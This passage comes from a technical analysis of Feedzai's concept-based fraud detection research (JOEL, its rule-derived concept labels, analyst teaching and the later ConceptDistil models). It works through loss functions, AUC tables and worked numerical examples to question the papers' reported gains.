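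In an invented example, a fraudulent payment has a suspicious payment method but not a suspicious email address, so its labels for "suspicious payment" and "suspicious email" are 1 and 0. The network currently predicts 0.6 and 0.3. With decision weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1.5, $u=-1.5+2\times0.6+1\times0.3=0$, so the fraud probability is 50% and the decision error $q-y$ is $0.5-1=-0.5$.

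| | Suspicious payment | Suspicious email |
|---|---|---|
| Concept label | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted probability | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gradient from the decision loss | −0.24 | −0.105 |
| Gradient from the printed concept loss | −0.40 | 0 |
| Gradient from the two-term concept loss | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| Total with the printed loss | −0.64 | −0.105 |
| Total with the two-term loss | −0.64 | +0.195 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so a negative total raises the prediction. For simplicity, this example applies one step of size 1 directly to the raw scores. "Suspicious payment" rises from 0.60 to 0.74 under either loss, as it should. Under the printed loss, "suspicious email" also rises, from 0.30 to 0.32, although nothing is wrong with the email address. This happens because the decision layer treats suspicious emails as evidence of fraud, so raising that score reduces the error on a fraudulent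 payment. The two-term loss outweighs this effect and lowers the score to 0.26. The more accurate concept score makes the decision slightly worse. With the decision weights held fixed, the fraud probability reaches 56%, compared with 58% under the printed loss.

The missing term could matter a great deal over many payments. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* that a network trained only on present labels can minimise its loss by predicting every label for every case. JOEL's decision loss would partly prevent this, because legitimate payments would lower the fraud concepts' scores. But those scores would then tend to rise and fall with the fraud score instead of following the concepts' own labels.

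It is unclear whether Feedzai's code omitted the term. The one-term form is correct for the decision, where the class probabilities sum to 1 and raising the right one lowers the other. Concept probabilities are independent, so the one-term form is wrong for them, and the formula may have been carried over from the decision task in the write-up. Belém and colleagues repeat the formula in a patent filing and add the weight $\alpha$ between the two losses, but the filing draws on the JOEL paper and is not independent evidence. The published concept scores can't show whether the code omitted the term either, because AUC depends only on how the network ranks payments. A network that gave every payment a high probability of "suspicious email" could still rank them well.

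Even with the correct loss, training on the decision can move concept predictions away from their labels. Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) call this "task contamination" in *ConceptDistil*, a later Feedzai system that does use binary cross-entropy. They use the term for training that improves the other task by degrading concepts the network had already learned correctly.

The patent filing presents the hierarchical design as a way to make explanations faithful, because the network calculates the decision only from the concept layer. But a concept score that has absorbed some information about fraud in general can contribute to the decision without representing anything about an email address. In the JOEL paper, Balayan and colleagues are more cautious, writing that explaining decisions with concepts does not necessarily mean that the network "leverages their meaning in its predictive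 task". They still expect the concepts to be closely related to the decision, and hope they will guide a skilled analyst.

### Concept labels from fraud rules

The retailer had fraud labels for millions of payments but no concept labels. Three of Feedzai's fraud experts eventually labelled 1,561 payments by hand, far too few to train such a network from scratch. Balayan and colleagues therefore used distant supervision, which means producing labels automatically from existing knowledge, here the retailer's rules.

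In *ARMS*, Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) describe how such rules work at Feedzai's clients. Each rule has a condition and an action, which is to accept the payment, decline it or alert an analyst. A payment may trigger no rules, one or several, and priorities determine which action is taken when the rules conflict. Only the condition matters for labelling, because a human expert wrote it for a reason, and that reason often corresponds to a concept.

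Balayan and colleagues linked the rules to concepts in the taxonomy, and fraud specialists checked the roughly 300 links. In one example from the paper, a rule that detects risky styles of product in an order maps to the concept "suspicious items". In another, a rule that checks whether a customer has tried a certain number of cards in the past week maps to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".

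A payment that triggers both rules and no others receives these three labels and a zero for each of the other nine concepts. A computer can label every payment on record this way. The experts judge rules instead of individual payments, so they do the same amount of work for a thousand payments as for nine million.

The labels are noisy, partly because innocent behavior can trigger a rule. A customer whose bank keeps refusing a valid card may try several cards in a week and be labeled a "suspicious customer". Rules also go out of date. Aparício and colleagues illustrate how, as fraud patterns change, an alert rule that starts out with a good record can end up flagging only legitimate payments. A label based on that rule would still mark those payments as suspicious.

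Zeros are less reliable still. A zero for "suspicious billing shipping" can mean that the addresses are fine or that no rule checks for the particular problem they have. According to Cole and colleagues, perhaps the most common approach when only present labels are available is to treat every unobserved label as absent. In their experiments on images, even a few false absences could significantly reduce performance. They tried several remedies, including giving less weight to the loss on absent labels. In JOEL, a lower weight would keep the second term of the concept loss but reduce the influence of unreliable zeros.

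The problem is worst for the three concepts that describe legitimate payments. The retailer's rules are meant to detect anomalies, and only a small fraction of them correspond to legitimate behaviour. Some rules that accept payments match no concept in JOEL's taxonomy. One of Aparício and colleagues' examples accepts any payment to which the model gives a fraud score below 0.5. A payment from a regular customer whose details all match may therefore trigger no informative rule. The procedure then assigns zeros to "all details match", "nothing suspicious" and "good customer history", which are the concepts an analyst would choose. Since about 98% of the payments are legitimate, such errors could affect a large part of the data.

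Experiments on photographs suggest that wrong concept labels can make a hierarchical model's decisions much less accurate. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped concept labels before training. On a dataset of 200 bird classes, decision accuracy fell from 74% with clean labels to 50% with a fifth of the concept labels flipped, and to 4% with two fifths flipped. On a dataset of animals, flipping a fifth lowered accuracy only from 86% to 82%. On both datasets, flipping the concept labels alone lowered accuracy almost as much as flipping both the concept and decision labels.

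These figures don't transfer directly to fraud, where the decision is binary and the label errors are not random. Random errors give a network no consistent pattern to learn, but a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time its condition holds, so the network can learn the mistake as part of the concept. It may then predict the labels accurately while being wrong about the payments.

### Hierarchical and parallel models compared

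The experiment used about 9.3 million payments, which Balayan and colleagues divided by date into four periods.

| Period | Share of payments | Fraud rate | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 47% | 2.5% | Fitting the weights |
| Validation | 16% | 1.7% | Deciding when to stop training and setting thresholds |
| Test | 9% | 1.5% | Choosing the best model |
| Production | 28% | 1.5% | Evaluating the chosen model |

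Splitting the data by date is a stricter test than splitting it at random, because fraudsters change their methods and a deployed model is only used on later payments. The researchers also left two months between the test and production periods to imitate the delay between choosing a model and deploying it.

The researchers trained 71 hierarchical models and 71 parallel ones with different settings, such as the number and size of the hidden layers. Both kinds learned from the same fraud labels and the same rule-derived concepts. They then chose the model with the highest fraud recall at a 3% false positive rate, using concept scores only to break ties.

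The best hierarchical model had a recall of 22.81% at this threshold, and the best parallel model 19.95%. The test period contained roughly 840,000 payments, of which about 12,600 were fraudulent, so the hierarchical model caught about 2,900 frauds and the parallel model about 2,500. Each also raised some 25,000 false alarms.

Hierarchical models took the first eleven places. The best parallel model came twelfth and was the only parallel model in the top fifteen. This ranking is better evidence than the gap between the best model of each kind, because one lucky run could produce the top model but not all eleven. On this retailer's data, then, computing the decision from the concepts worked better for catching fraud than computing the two side by side.

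The size of the advantage is less certain. Balayan and colleagues used the test period both to pick the best of these models and to measure its recall, which tends to make the reported recall somewhat too high. The best parallel model was selected in a similar way, so the gap may be less affected than the scores themselves. But the paper reports no recall for the production period, so it doesn't show whether the gap was still there months later.

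Some parallel models predicted the concepts better than the hierarchical models did, but caught less fraud. This may be because a parallel network trains its concept layer only to fit the concept labels, while in a hierarchical network, gradients from the decision also train that layer to produce outputs useful for the decision. The researchers accepted this trade-off in advance by selecting models for fraud recall. A firm that cared mainly about the explanations might have chosen a parallel model from the same experiment.

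All 142 models learned from concept labels, so the experiment compares two ways of using concepts but can't show whether learning them makes the decisions better or worse. Testing that would require a decision-only network trained on the same payments with the same range of settings. The retailer's existing model would have been another useful benchmark, but the paper doesn't report its recall on the test payments.

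A second missing control is a hierarchical network with the concept loss switched off. It would have the same narrow layer before the decision, but the units in that layer would not be trained to represent the concepts. If it caught as much fraud as JOEL, the advantage over the parallel models would come from the architecture rather than the concepts.

Two years later, Bento and colleagues, who include three of JOEL's five authors, listed JOEL among approaches that perform below par on the main classification task. They attributed this to known trade-offs in multi-task learning, but they cited general work on such trade-offs rather than a measurement of JOEL, so the effect of its concepts on classification performance remains unknown. Their remark does show that Feedzai's own researchers did not regard the 2020 result as proof that concepts improve fraud detection.

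### Concept scores on later payments

On the production payments, the selected JOEL model had a mean concept AUC of 0.8446, measured against the rule-derived labels.

| Concept | AUC | Concept | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed ordering | 0.947 | Suspicious device | 0.886 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.940 | Suspicious items | 0.850 |
| Suspicious email | 0.938 | Good customer history | 0.837 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.919 | Nothing suspicious | 0.717 |
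| Suspicious payment | 0.916 | All details match | 0.647 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.892 | Suspicious delivery | 0.647 |

The nine fraud concepts average 0.88 and the three legitimate ones 0.73, much as the coverage of the rules would suggest. "Suspicious delivery" scored low for a fraud concept. Only five rules correspond to it, and all five are rare in the data, so the network had few examples to learn from. "Good customer history" scored 0.837 despite poor coverage. A customer's history may be easier to recover from the payment data than a general absence of suspicion, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

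These scores show that the network can reproduce the rules' labels on payments from a later period. This is easier than recognising what an analyst would see, because the rules are calculations on payment data and a network with access to much of the same data can learn to approximate them. "High speed ordering" may have the highest score because a rule can define it by counting recent orders. When Belém and colleagues later compared rule-derived and human labels on Feedzai data, they found little overlap.

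The scores also cover all payments, whereas analysts review only the uncertain ones. At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, about 15% of the payments in the review band were fraudulent, compared with 1.5% in JOEL's production data. A random pair drawn from all payments often includes an obviously harmless one, which makes the pair easy to rank. Pairs from the review band are more alike, so JOEL's concept AUC could well be lower on the payments that analysts need explained.

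The retailer's system also runs the rules before the model, so by the time JOEL sees a payment, a simple lookup could supply the payment's rule-derived concepts exactly. JOEL can add something only where it goes beyond the rules, for example by giving a high probability of "suspicious email" to a payment that narrowly avoids triggering any rule about emails. This counts as an error under the rule-derived labels. Only an analyst who looks at the payment can tell whether the network made a mistake or found something the rules missed.

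## What the fraud analysts' corrections changed in JOEL

JOEL's designers wanted analysts to correct the network as part of their daily work. In Balayan and colleagues' plan, JOEL first trains on the rule-derived labels and then enters a human teaching stage. An analyst sees JOEL's score and concepts for each payment, makes her own decision and reports the concepts behind it. After every $b$ reviews (the paper gives no value for $b$), the system uses this feedback to update the network's weights. Most fraud systems learn from analysts only when engineers train a new model, which can take months. To keep poor feedback out, only analysts who reach a minimum accuracy may teach.

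Three of Feedzai's fraud experts reviewed 1,561 payments, recording a fraud decision for each and choosing the concepts they had noticed from the taxonomy. The researchers trained JOEL on the first 800 payments and used the next 200 to choose between training settings. They then retrained the best version on all 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 561. The paper doesn't describe the analysts correcting JOEL's own predictions, and it reports a single comparison, before and after training. The result therefore shows what 1,000 human-labelled payments add to a model already trained using rules. It can't show how JOEL would develop over many rounds in which each update changes what the next analyst sees.

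For the teaching stage, the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, from 0.0001 to 0.05. JOEL's first stage used the Adam optimiser, which typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. If the teaching stage also used Adam, shifting a weight by 0.5 would take about 5,000 updates at the old rate and 10 at the new one. With 800 payments in batches of, say, 32, the network gets only 25 updates per pass, so the old rate would have changed very little. But the new rate risks letting a few hundred payments overwrite what the network learned from more than four million.

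### Concept scores before and after teaching

All scores below come from the 561 test payments and use the analysts' concept labels. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Concept | AUC before teaching | AUC after teaching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.291 | 0.712 | +0.421 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.476 | 0.722 | +0.246 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.594 | 0.753 | +0.159 |
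| Suspicious email | 0.623 | 0.722 | +0.099 |
| All details match | 0.350 | 0.398 | +0.048 |
| Suspicious device | 0.735 | 0.780 | +0.045 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.596 | 0.637 | +0.041 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.697 | 0.717 | +0.020 |
| High speed ordering | 0.737 | 0.687 | −0.049 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.415 | 0.343 | −0.073 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.462 | 0.364 | −0.098 |
| Good customer history | 0.425 | 0.327 | −0.098 |
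| Published mean | 0.5393 | 0.6125 | +0.0732 |

Eight concepts improved and four got worse. Six were below 0.5 before teaching, and four still were afterwards.

### The fall from 0.84 to 0.54

The same network had a mean concept AUC of 0.8446 on the rule-derived labels of later payments. On the analysts' labels, before any teaching, the mean was 0.5393, barely better than chance. Balayan and colleagues conclude that the model trained on rules "is able to generalize the explanations", which is true for the rules' labels on later payments but hardly for the concepts that analysts reported.

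Much of the fall probably occurs because the rules label different concepts from the ones analysts notice. Belém and colleagues found little overlap between the two kinds of label, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of concepts two lists share divided by the number of distinct concepts across both. Suppose the rules label a payment "suspicious items", "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment", while an analyst ticks "suspicious payment" and "suspicious email". The lists share one concept out of four, so the similarity is 0.25. A network that copied the rules perfectly would still disagree with the analyst on three of these four concepts.

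The payments changed along with the labels, which makes the fall harder to interpret. The paper doesn't say how the researchers chose the 1,561 payments. In the human-labelled set of about 1,300 payments that Belém and colleagues used a year later, 37% were fraudulent, compared with 1.5% in JOEL's production data. If JOEL's analysts also reviewed mostly suspicious payments, the harder ranking task would pull the scores towards 0.5, but it wouldn't readily explain a score of 0.29. The researchers could have separated the two causes by scoring JOEL against the rule-derived labels of the same 561 payments. They could also have scored the rules directly against the analysts' labels.

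The fall in AUC varied widely between concepts. "High speed ordering" had the highest AUC on both the rules' labels (0.947) and the analysts' (0.737), perhaps because analysts, like the rules, count recent orders. "Suspicious customer" had the second-highest AUC on the rules' labels, at 0.940, but only 0.462 on the analysts'. "Suspicious items" fell furthest, from 0.850 to 0.291. Analysts may call items suspicious for reasons that the rules don't cover, such as an odd combination of goods.

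Park and colleagues found a similar concentration when they added random errors to concept labels. A susceptible subset of concepts lost far more accuracy than average, and errors in those concepts caused most of the model's loss in performance. For a firm in Feedzai's position, this suggests having analysts label a few hundred payments before training to find out which rules produce labels they would accept, since a high AUC on rule-derived labels can't show this.

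### Where the improvement came from

The concepts "suspicious items", "suspicious IP" and "suspicious billing shipping" gained a combined 0.825. The net gain over all twelve concepts was 0.760, so the other nine had a small combined loss. "Suspicious items" alone accounts for more than half of the net gain.

That concept began with an AUC of 0.291, which means that JOEL usually gave higher scores to payments in which the analysts saw no suspicious items. Reversing the ranking, by negating that one output, would have raised the AUC to 1 − 0.291 = 0.709. Teaching raised it to 0.712, so the largest improvement in the experiment was about the same as the reversal would have given.

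Applying the same trick to the whole model, by reversing all six concepts that started below 0.5, would have raised the average of the twelve rows to 0.630 without any training, compared with 0.597 after teaching. This comparison favours the trick, because it uses the test results to choose which outputs to reverse. An engineer would have to choose using other labelled payments, such as the 200 set aside for validation, and might choose wrongly for the two concepts that were close to 0.5. Still, reversing outputs takes very little effort, and human teaching ought to produce better results than it does.

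Teaching greatly improved two of the six concepts that began below 0.5. "All details match" improved a little and the other three got worse, although Balayan and colleagues write that teaching improved the concepts that the model "initially struggled to predict". The concepts for legitimate payments did especially badly, with their average falling from 0.397 to 0.356. After teaching, if an analyst had marked one payment "good customer history" and not another, JOEL gave the marked payment the lower score about two times in three, so relying on that concept would be worse than ignoring it.

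The AUCs after teaching follow a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss. Eight of the nine fraud concepts are between 0.64 and 0.78, and all three legitimate ones are between 0.32 and 0.40. This is roughly what one would expect if every concept score mostly rose with how suspicious the payment looked overall. Payments with a suspicious email address or device would tend to score high on every concept, and payments with a good customer history would tend to score low on every concept, including "good customer history". The ninth fraud concept, "suspicious customer", doesn't fit this explanation, since its AUC is 0.364. One could test the explanation by replacing each fraud concept's score with JOEL's fraud score and seeing whether the AUCs fall. If they didn't, the separate concepts would give the analyst little information beyond the fraud score.

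### The 13.57% figure

The paper's abstract says that human teaching improved the quality of the explanations by approximately 13.57%, and the abstract by Balayan and colleagues on Feedzai's website still gave this figure in August 2026. It is the relative increase in the published means:

$$\frac{0.6125-0.5393}{0.5393}\approx 13.57\%$$

The twelve printed rows average 0.533 before teaching and 0.597 after it, a relative increase of about 11.9%, and these averages don't match those means. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the paper prints every AUC to four decimal places. For the rule-derived labels, the printed rows average exactly the published 0.8446, so that mean is an ordinary average.

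One possible explanation is that the published means include concepts missing from the table. Belém and colleagues later used 14 concepts, and one of the network's output layers in the JOEL paper has size 14. Two extra concepts would produce the published means if they averaged 0.575 before teaching and 0.707 after, which is quite plausible. A misprinted entry in each column would also explain the mismatch. The discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the result, but the published scores support the smaller figure.

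A percentage increase in AUC is also hard to interpret, because random guessing already scores 0.5. Going by the published means, JOEL ranked a payment with a given concept above one without it about 54% of the time before teaching and 61% afterwards.

The AUCs for five of the twelve concepts changed by 0.05 or less, and some of these changes may be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how often each concept occurs, but if one were present in 56 of the 561 test payments, an AUC of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.04, by a common approximation. The uncertainty in the change may be smaller than in either score because both versions of JOEL ranked the same payments, but the published table doesn't give enough information to calculate it. The gains for "suspicious items" and "suspicious IP" are too large to dismiss as chance.

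Balayan and colleagues report no repeated runs either. A network's results vary with the random order of its training data and with the units that dropout switches off, and a high learning rate on a small dataset can increase this variation. Repeating the teaching stage ten times would have taken little computing, given 1,000 payments and a small network. Belém and colleagues used two random seeds in their experiments and called for more. *DiConStruct* (2024), which presents a later explanation model tested on merchant fraud data, reports a spread for each result, such as a concept accuracy of 82.45% ± 0.13.

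### The missing fraud result

The JOEL paper reports no fraud recall after human teaching, although it concludes that such teaching "can lead to significant gains in predictive accuracy and explainability". The recall it does report, 22.81% at a 3% false positive rate, is for the model before any training on the analysts' labels. It also gives no fraud recall for the untaught model on the 561 test payments, so recall before and after teaching can't be compared.

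Earlier in the paper, Balayan and colleagues use "predictive accuracy" for the decision task, where they expect feedback to improve "both its predictive accuracy and explainability", though here the phrase might mean accuracy at predicting concepts. Their discussion of the results claims only better explanations. The abstract of Balayan's master's thesis, *Human-Interpretable Explanations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, also claims only better explanations, and it gives no figure for fraud detection. No published figure therefore supports the claim that teaching improved JOEL's decisions.

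The researchers could have measured this without more work from the analysts. The production period contains about 2.6 million payments, roughly 39,000 of them fraudulent, and the retailer already knew which ones. Running the model on these payments before and after teaching would have given two recall figures precise enough to detect a small change. The 561 test payments are much less suitable. If 37% of them were fraudulent, a 3% false positive rate would allow only about ten false alarms, so the threshold would depend on a handful of legitimate payments.

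The result was hard to predict. Concepts that match the analysts' judgement more closely could help JOEL find fraud that the rules miss, but the decision layer had learned its weights from the old concept scores. In an invented example, the layer gives "suspicious items" a weight of 2, and teaching lowers that concept's score for a fraudulent payment from 0.8 to 0.2. The payment's raw fraud score drops by 1.2, and if nothing else changes, a fraud probability of 60% becomes 31%. The decision layer can adapt during teaching, but it has only 1,000 payments to learn new weights from.

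Belém and colleagues warn that a learning rate that causes steep updates, or training for too many passes, can make a model "unlearn the decision task". So they froze the hidden layers during the second stage of training and updated only the layers that output concepts and decisions. The JOEL paper mentions no such precaution, although its learning rate was 500 times higher in the teaching stage than in the first stage. Fraud recall may have dropped, and the concept scores can't rule that out.

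### The analysts as teachers

Before the teaching stage, the researchers ran a small test of the three analysts' fraud decisions without showing them any explanations. The analysts were right 63.6%, 61.2% and 59.7% of the time, all above the minimum of 50%. These figures seem low for professionals, but they are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many of the test payments were fraudulent.

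Jesus and colleagues tested the analysts on a sample of the online merchant's orders in which half were fraudulent. With the data alone, the analysts were 62% accurate. They caught 36% of the frauds and declined 16% of the legitimate payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same people at the merchant's actual fraud rate in the review band, 15%. Accuracy rose to 76.6%, and the analysts caught 49% of the frauds, but approving every payment would have been about 85% accurate. A minimum accuracy of 50% therefore excludes only people who do worse than a coin toss when half of the payments are fraudulent, and it excludes almost no one when fraud is rare. Recall at a known false positive rate would be a more useful entry test.

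Errors in the analysts' decisions could also have entered the training data. According to the paper's conclusion, JOEL learns from analysts' decisions as well as their concepts. If the teaching stage used those decisions as labels and the analysts did no better than in the test, nearly four in ten labels were wrong. The retailer's records of which payments turned out to be fraudulent would have been a better source of labels. The paper doesn't specify which source the researchers used.

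Accuracy on decisions is weak evidence of the quality of the concept labels. An analyst can correctly notice that the billing and shipping addresses don't match and still wrongly decline a customer who is sending a gift. A payment's fraud status eventually becomes known, but no later event establishes whether its items were "suspicious", so the best available check is whether several analysts report the same concepts for the same payment. The JOEL paper doesn't report how often they do.

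Jesus and colleagues measured agreement only on fraud decisions. Any two of their analysts agreed on 77% of the shared payments when they saw only the data. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.41. When the analysts also saw the model's score, kappa fell to −0.02. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the small number of shared payments exaggerated this drop. The drop is still a concern for JOEL's intended loop, in which analysts would report their concepts after seeing the model's output. Analysts could well agree less on a dozen loosely defined concepts than on whether to approve or decline a payment.

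Balayan and colleagues suggest that "incongruent mental representations between human experts" may be why four concepts got worse. One analyst might tick "nothing suspicious" for an ordinary payment from a regular customer, while another ticks "good customer history". Both are reasonable, but a network trained on both gets contradictory examples. Random disagreement would mostly push an AUC towards 0.5. Scores of 0.33 and 0.34 require a more systematic difference, such as one analyst having labelled most of the training payments and another most of the test payments. This could have happened, because the researchers split the payments in order, but they don't report who labelled which.

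They propose filtering the feedback to keep only what several teachers agree on. Suppose that three analysts each judge correctly whether a concept is present 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. All three would agree in 52% of cases, and in those cases they would be right more than 98% of the time. The remaining labels would be much cleaner, but collecting them would take three times as many reviews, and the system would discard the labels in nearly half of cases. Analysts who share the same training probably also share some mistakes, which agreement would not reveal. The filter would also tend to remove the difficult payments, which are the ones the retailer needs analysts for.

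## Feedzai's later models on fraud data

Between 2021 and 2024, Feedzai's researchers published three more papers on concepts in fraud detection, and during that time they stopped computing the fraud decision from the concepts. In the JOEL paper, Balayan and colleagues had argued that learning the concepts was likely to improve predictions. They also expected joint training to make the explanations "authentic", meaning the concepts would be the true reasons for a decision. By 2022, the group thought joint training made decisions worse, so its new models left the fraud classifier unchanged and attached a second model to explain it.

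### Combining rule-derived and human labels

In 2021, Belém and colleagues kept JOEL's hierarchical design but changed the training. They had about 6 million fraud-labelled payments from an online retailer. Experts had labelled the concepts in about 1,300 of them, and the retailer's rules supplied concept labels in bulk. The network predicted 14 concepts.

The baseline model learned only from human concept labels, which left it with 842 training payments. A two-stage strategy first trained the network on 4.8 million payments with rule-derived concepts, then fine-tuned it (continued the training) on the smaller but better set of human-labelled payments. Freezing the hidden layers reduces how many numbers the second stage has to adjust. If the last hidden layer had 32 units, as JOEL's did, the concept and decision layers would contain 492 adjustable numbers in total, compared with more than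 30,000 in the layers below.

The researchers also trained networks from scratch on mixed batches, in which 10% of the payments had human concept labels and the rest had rule-derived ones. Because only 842 payments had human labels, each would appear about 630 times during one pass through 4.8 million rule-labelled payments, which makes them easy to memorise.

The table gives approximate results on the human-labelled test payments.

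| Training | Fraud recall at a 5% false positive rate | Concept mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | Best model about 15% | Above 0.50 for only six models |
| Rule-derived labels only | Mostly above 50% | Mostly 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Rule-derived labels, then mixed batches | 45 to 80% | 0.28 to 0.40, or 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Mixed batches from the start | Mostly above 54% | Between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models |

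The best combination of the two scores came from a network that the researchers pre-trained on rule-derived labels and then fine-tuned on human labels alone.

On the explanation task, the best models trained on 842 human-labelled payments did better than models trained on 4.8 million rule-labelled ones. The two ranges in the third row also reflect the share of human labels in each model's batches, with higher mAP for models that had a larger share. Rule-derived labels are therefore a poor substitute for analysts' labels, although they may be a useful starting point.

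One reason may be that the rules' mistakes are systematic. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that image models learn distorted concepts when automatic labels are consistently wrong, for example when "sky" and "clouds" always appear together. Similarly, payments that trigger only the rule about the number of cards always get both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment", so the network can't learn from them to tell the two concepts apart.

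Better training methods can undo some of the damage from noisy labels. Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. Flipping a fifth of the concept labels had lowered accuracy on bird species by 24 points, and this method recovered 4 of them. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different concept loss also reduces the damage. In a patent filing, Belém and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of discarding rule-derived labels that match human ones poorly.

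### The gains of 417.8% and 9.26%

In their abstract, Belém and colleagues report relative improvements over the baseline of 417.8% on the decision task and 9.26% on the explanation task, but they don't give the exact scores behind these figures. The best baseline model had a fraud recall of about 15%, so the first increase would bring it to about 78%, near the top of the range for fine-tuned models. The second would match a rise in mAP from 0.54 to 0.59.

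The decision gain can't be credited to the concepts, because the baseline was trained to detect fraud on 842 payments and the other models on millions. Every payment had a reliable fraud label, whether or not anyone had labelled its concepts. An ordinary fraud model could have been trained on all 4.8 million, but the experiment didn't include one. Belém and colleagues acknowledge that the boost "is of no surprise" given how little data the baseline had. In the abstract, however, they attribute the improvements to "combining labels of heterogeneous quality" and don't mention the baseline's small training set.

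The explanation gain comes from a fairer comparison, because both models learned from the same kind of human concept labels. But the two-stage model also had millions of extra payments and their fraud labels. Its hidden layers may have learned useful patterns, such as how fast orders arrive, from the fraud labels alone. The researchers could have tested whether the rule-derived concepts contributed anything by pre-training a network on fraud labels only and then fine-tuning it on the same 842 payments.

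The size of the explanation gain is also uncertain. At most about 460 human-labelled payments remained for validation and testing, and the researchers used the test payments to compare many models. The two-stage strategy had a second round of settings to try, which gave it more chances to score well by luck.

### Joint training against ordinary fraud models

The missing comparison appeared a year later in an appendix to *ConceptDistil*. Bento and colleagues trained three kinds of fraud model on 4.8 million payments, tuned each over 50 rounds, and tested them on a million later payments.

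| Model | Fraud recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees, no concepts) | 68.31% |
| Neural network (no concepts) | 65.55% |
| Self-explaining network (decision computed from concepts) | 60.59% |

The fairest comparison for the self-explaining network is with the ordinary neural network, whose recall was five percentage points higher. If 2% of the test payments were fraudulent, as in the whole dataset, the self-explaining network missed about 1,000 more frauds than the ordinary network and about 1,500 more than LightGBM.

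These are single results for the best model of each kind, with no measure of how much they would vary. *DiConStruct*, the group's 2024 paper, reports a recall of 63.35% for the best neural network on what appears to be the same data, so a new search for good settings can evidently change recall by two percentage points. The comparison also can't show whether the concept labels or the narrow concept layer caused the loss. Even so, it is Feedzai's most direct evidence on whether concepts improve fraud decisions, and it suggests that concepts made those decisions worse.

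The analysts' own labels may explain this. Bento and colleagues report how often each of six concepts occurred in payments that were hard for their fraud system to classify.

| Concept | Legitimate payments | Fraudulent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Good customer history | 27.9% | 14.3% |
| High speed ordering | 8.5% | 19.8% |
| Suspicious delivery | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| Suspicious device | 8.8% | 20.6% |
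| Suspicious email | 18.9% | 30.2% |
| Suspicious items | 17.2% | 22.2% |

Each concept is only weakly related to fraud. Declining every payment with a "suspicious device" would stop about 21% of the frauds in this sample and turn away 9% of the legitimate customers. A model that used only these six concepts to decide would lose much of the information in the raw payment data.

### ConceptDistil's imitation of a finished classifier

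Bento and colleagues responded by separating the two tasks. The retailer can use whichever fraud classifier works best, and a second model, called a surrogate explainer, supplies the concepts. The explainer is trained to imitate the classifier's scores, a technique called distillation. Distillation needs only those scores from the classifier, so the method works for decision trees as well as neural networks.

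The researchers also changed how they produced concept labels. Analysts labelled 2,643 payments, and the researchers used 1,934 of them to train "Concept Teachers", random forests that predict each concept. The teachers' inputs include the triggered rules and the analysts' past decisions. In JOEL, experts had decided in advance which concepts each rule implied. The teachers instead learn from the analysts' labels how well each rule predicts each concept. The trained teachers then supplied concept probabilities for another 460,000 payments.

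On 506 human-labelled test payments, the teachers had a mean concept AUC of 75.7%, and a neural network trained on their labels reached 78.1%. After human teaching, JOEL had averaged about 64% on the same six concepts, although on different payments. The newer system had nearly twice as many human labels to learn from and used them differently, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. This comparison is still the best evidence in the series that Feedzai's concept predictions improved.

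ConceptDistil has two parts. A concept model estimates the probability $p_i$ of each concept $i$. A separate attention network reads the same payment data and gives each concept a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the surrogate's imitation of the fraud score is

$$\hat s=\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i$$

In an invented example, the classifier gives a payment a score of 0.70.

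| Concept | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious device | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Suspicious email | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Good customer history | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Surrogate's score | | | 0.58 |

The analyst can see which concepts are probably present and how much each contributes to the score. But every contribution is positive or zero, so the explanation can never show that a concept is evidence against fraud. Suppose a payment gets a low fraud score mainly because the customer has a long, clean record. "Good customer history" then has a high probability, and giving it much weight would raise the surrogate's score, so the surrogate can match the low score only by giving almost no weight to the concept that matters most.

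### Fidelity and the blocked gradient

Bento and colleagues measure how well the surrogate imitates the classifier by its fidelity, which is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two models' scores. In the example, the scores differ by 0.12, so the fidelity for that payment is 88%.

Training minimises a weighted sum of an imitation loss and a concept loss. The researchers were concerned about task contamination, which here means that the imitation loss damages the concepts. In the example, the surrogate's score is too low, so the imitation loss pushes up all three concept probabilities in proportion to their weights. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients are −0.30, −0.15 and −0.05. The imitation loss therefore pushes up the probability of "good customer history" on a payment that the classifier scores as risky, whatever the concept label.

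One variant of ConceptDistil blocks this gradient, so that the imitation loss updates only the attention network and the concept model learns only from concept labels. Another variant trains the concept model first, then trains the attention network on the concept model's predictions. The table shows the results, in per cent, for surrogates of both fraud classifiers.

| Model | Fidelity to LightGBM | Concept AUC | Fidelity to neural network | Concept AUC |
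|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no concepts | 93.31 | – | 98.44 | – |
| Concepts only, no imitation | – | 78.12 | – | 78.12 |
| ConceptDistil, standard | 91.43 | 76.43 | 97.10 | 77.16 |
| ConceptDistil, two stages | 88.07 | 78.12 | 94.73 | 78.12 |
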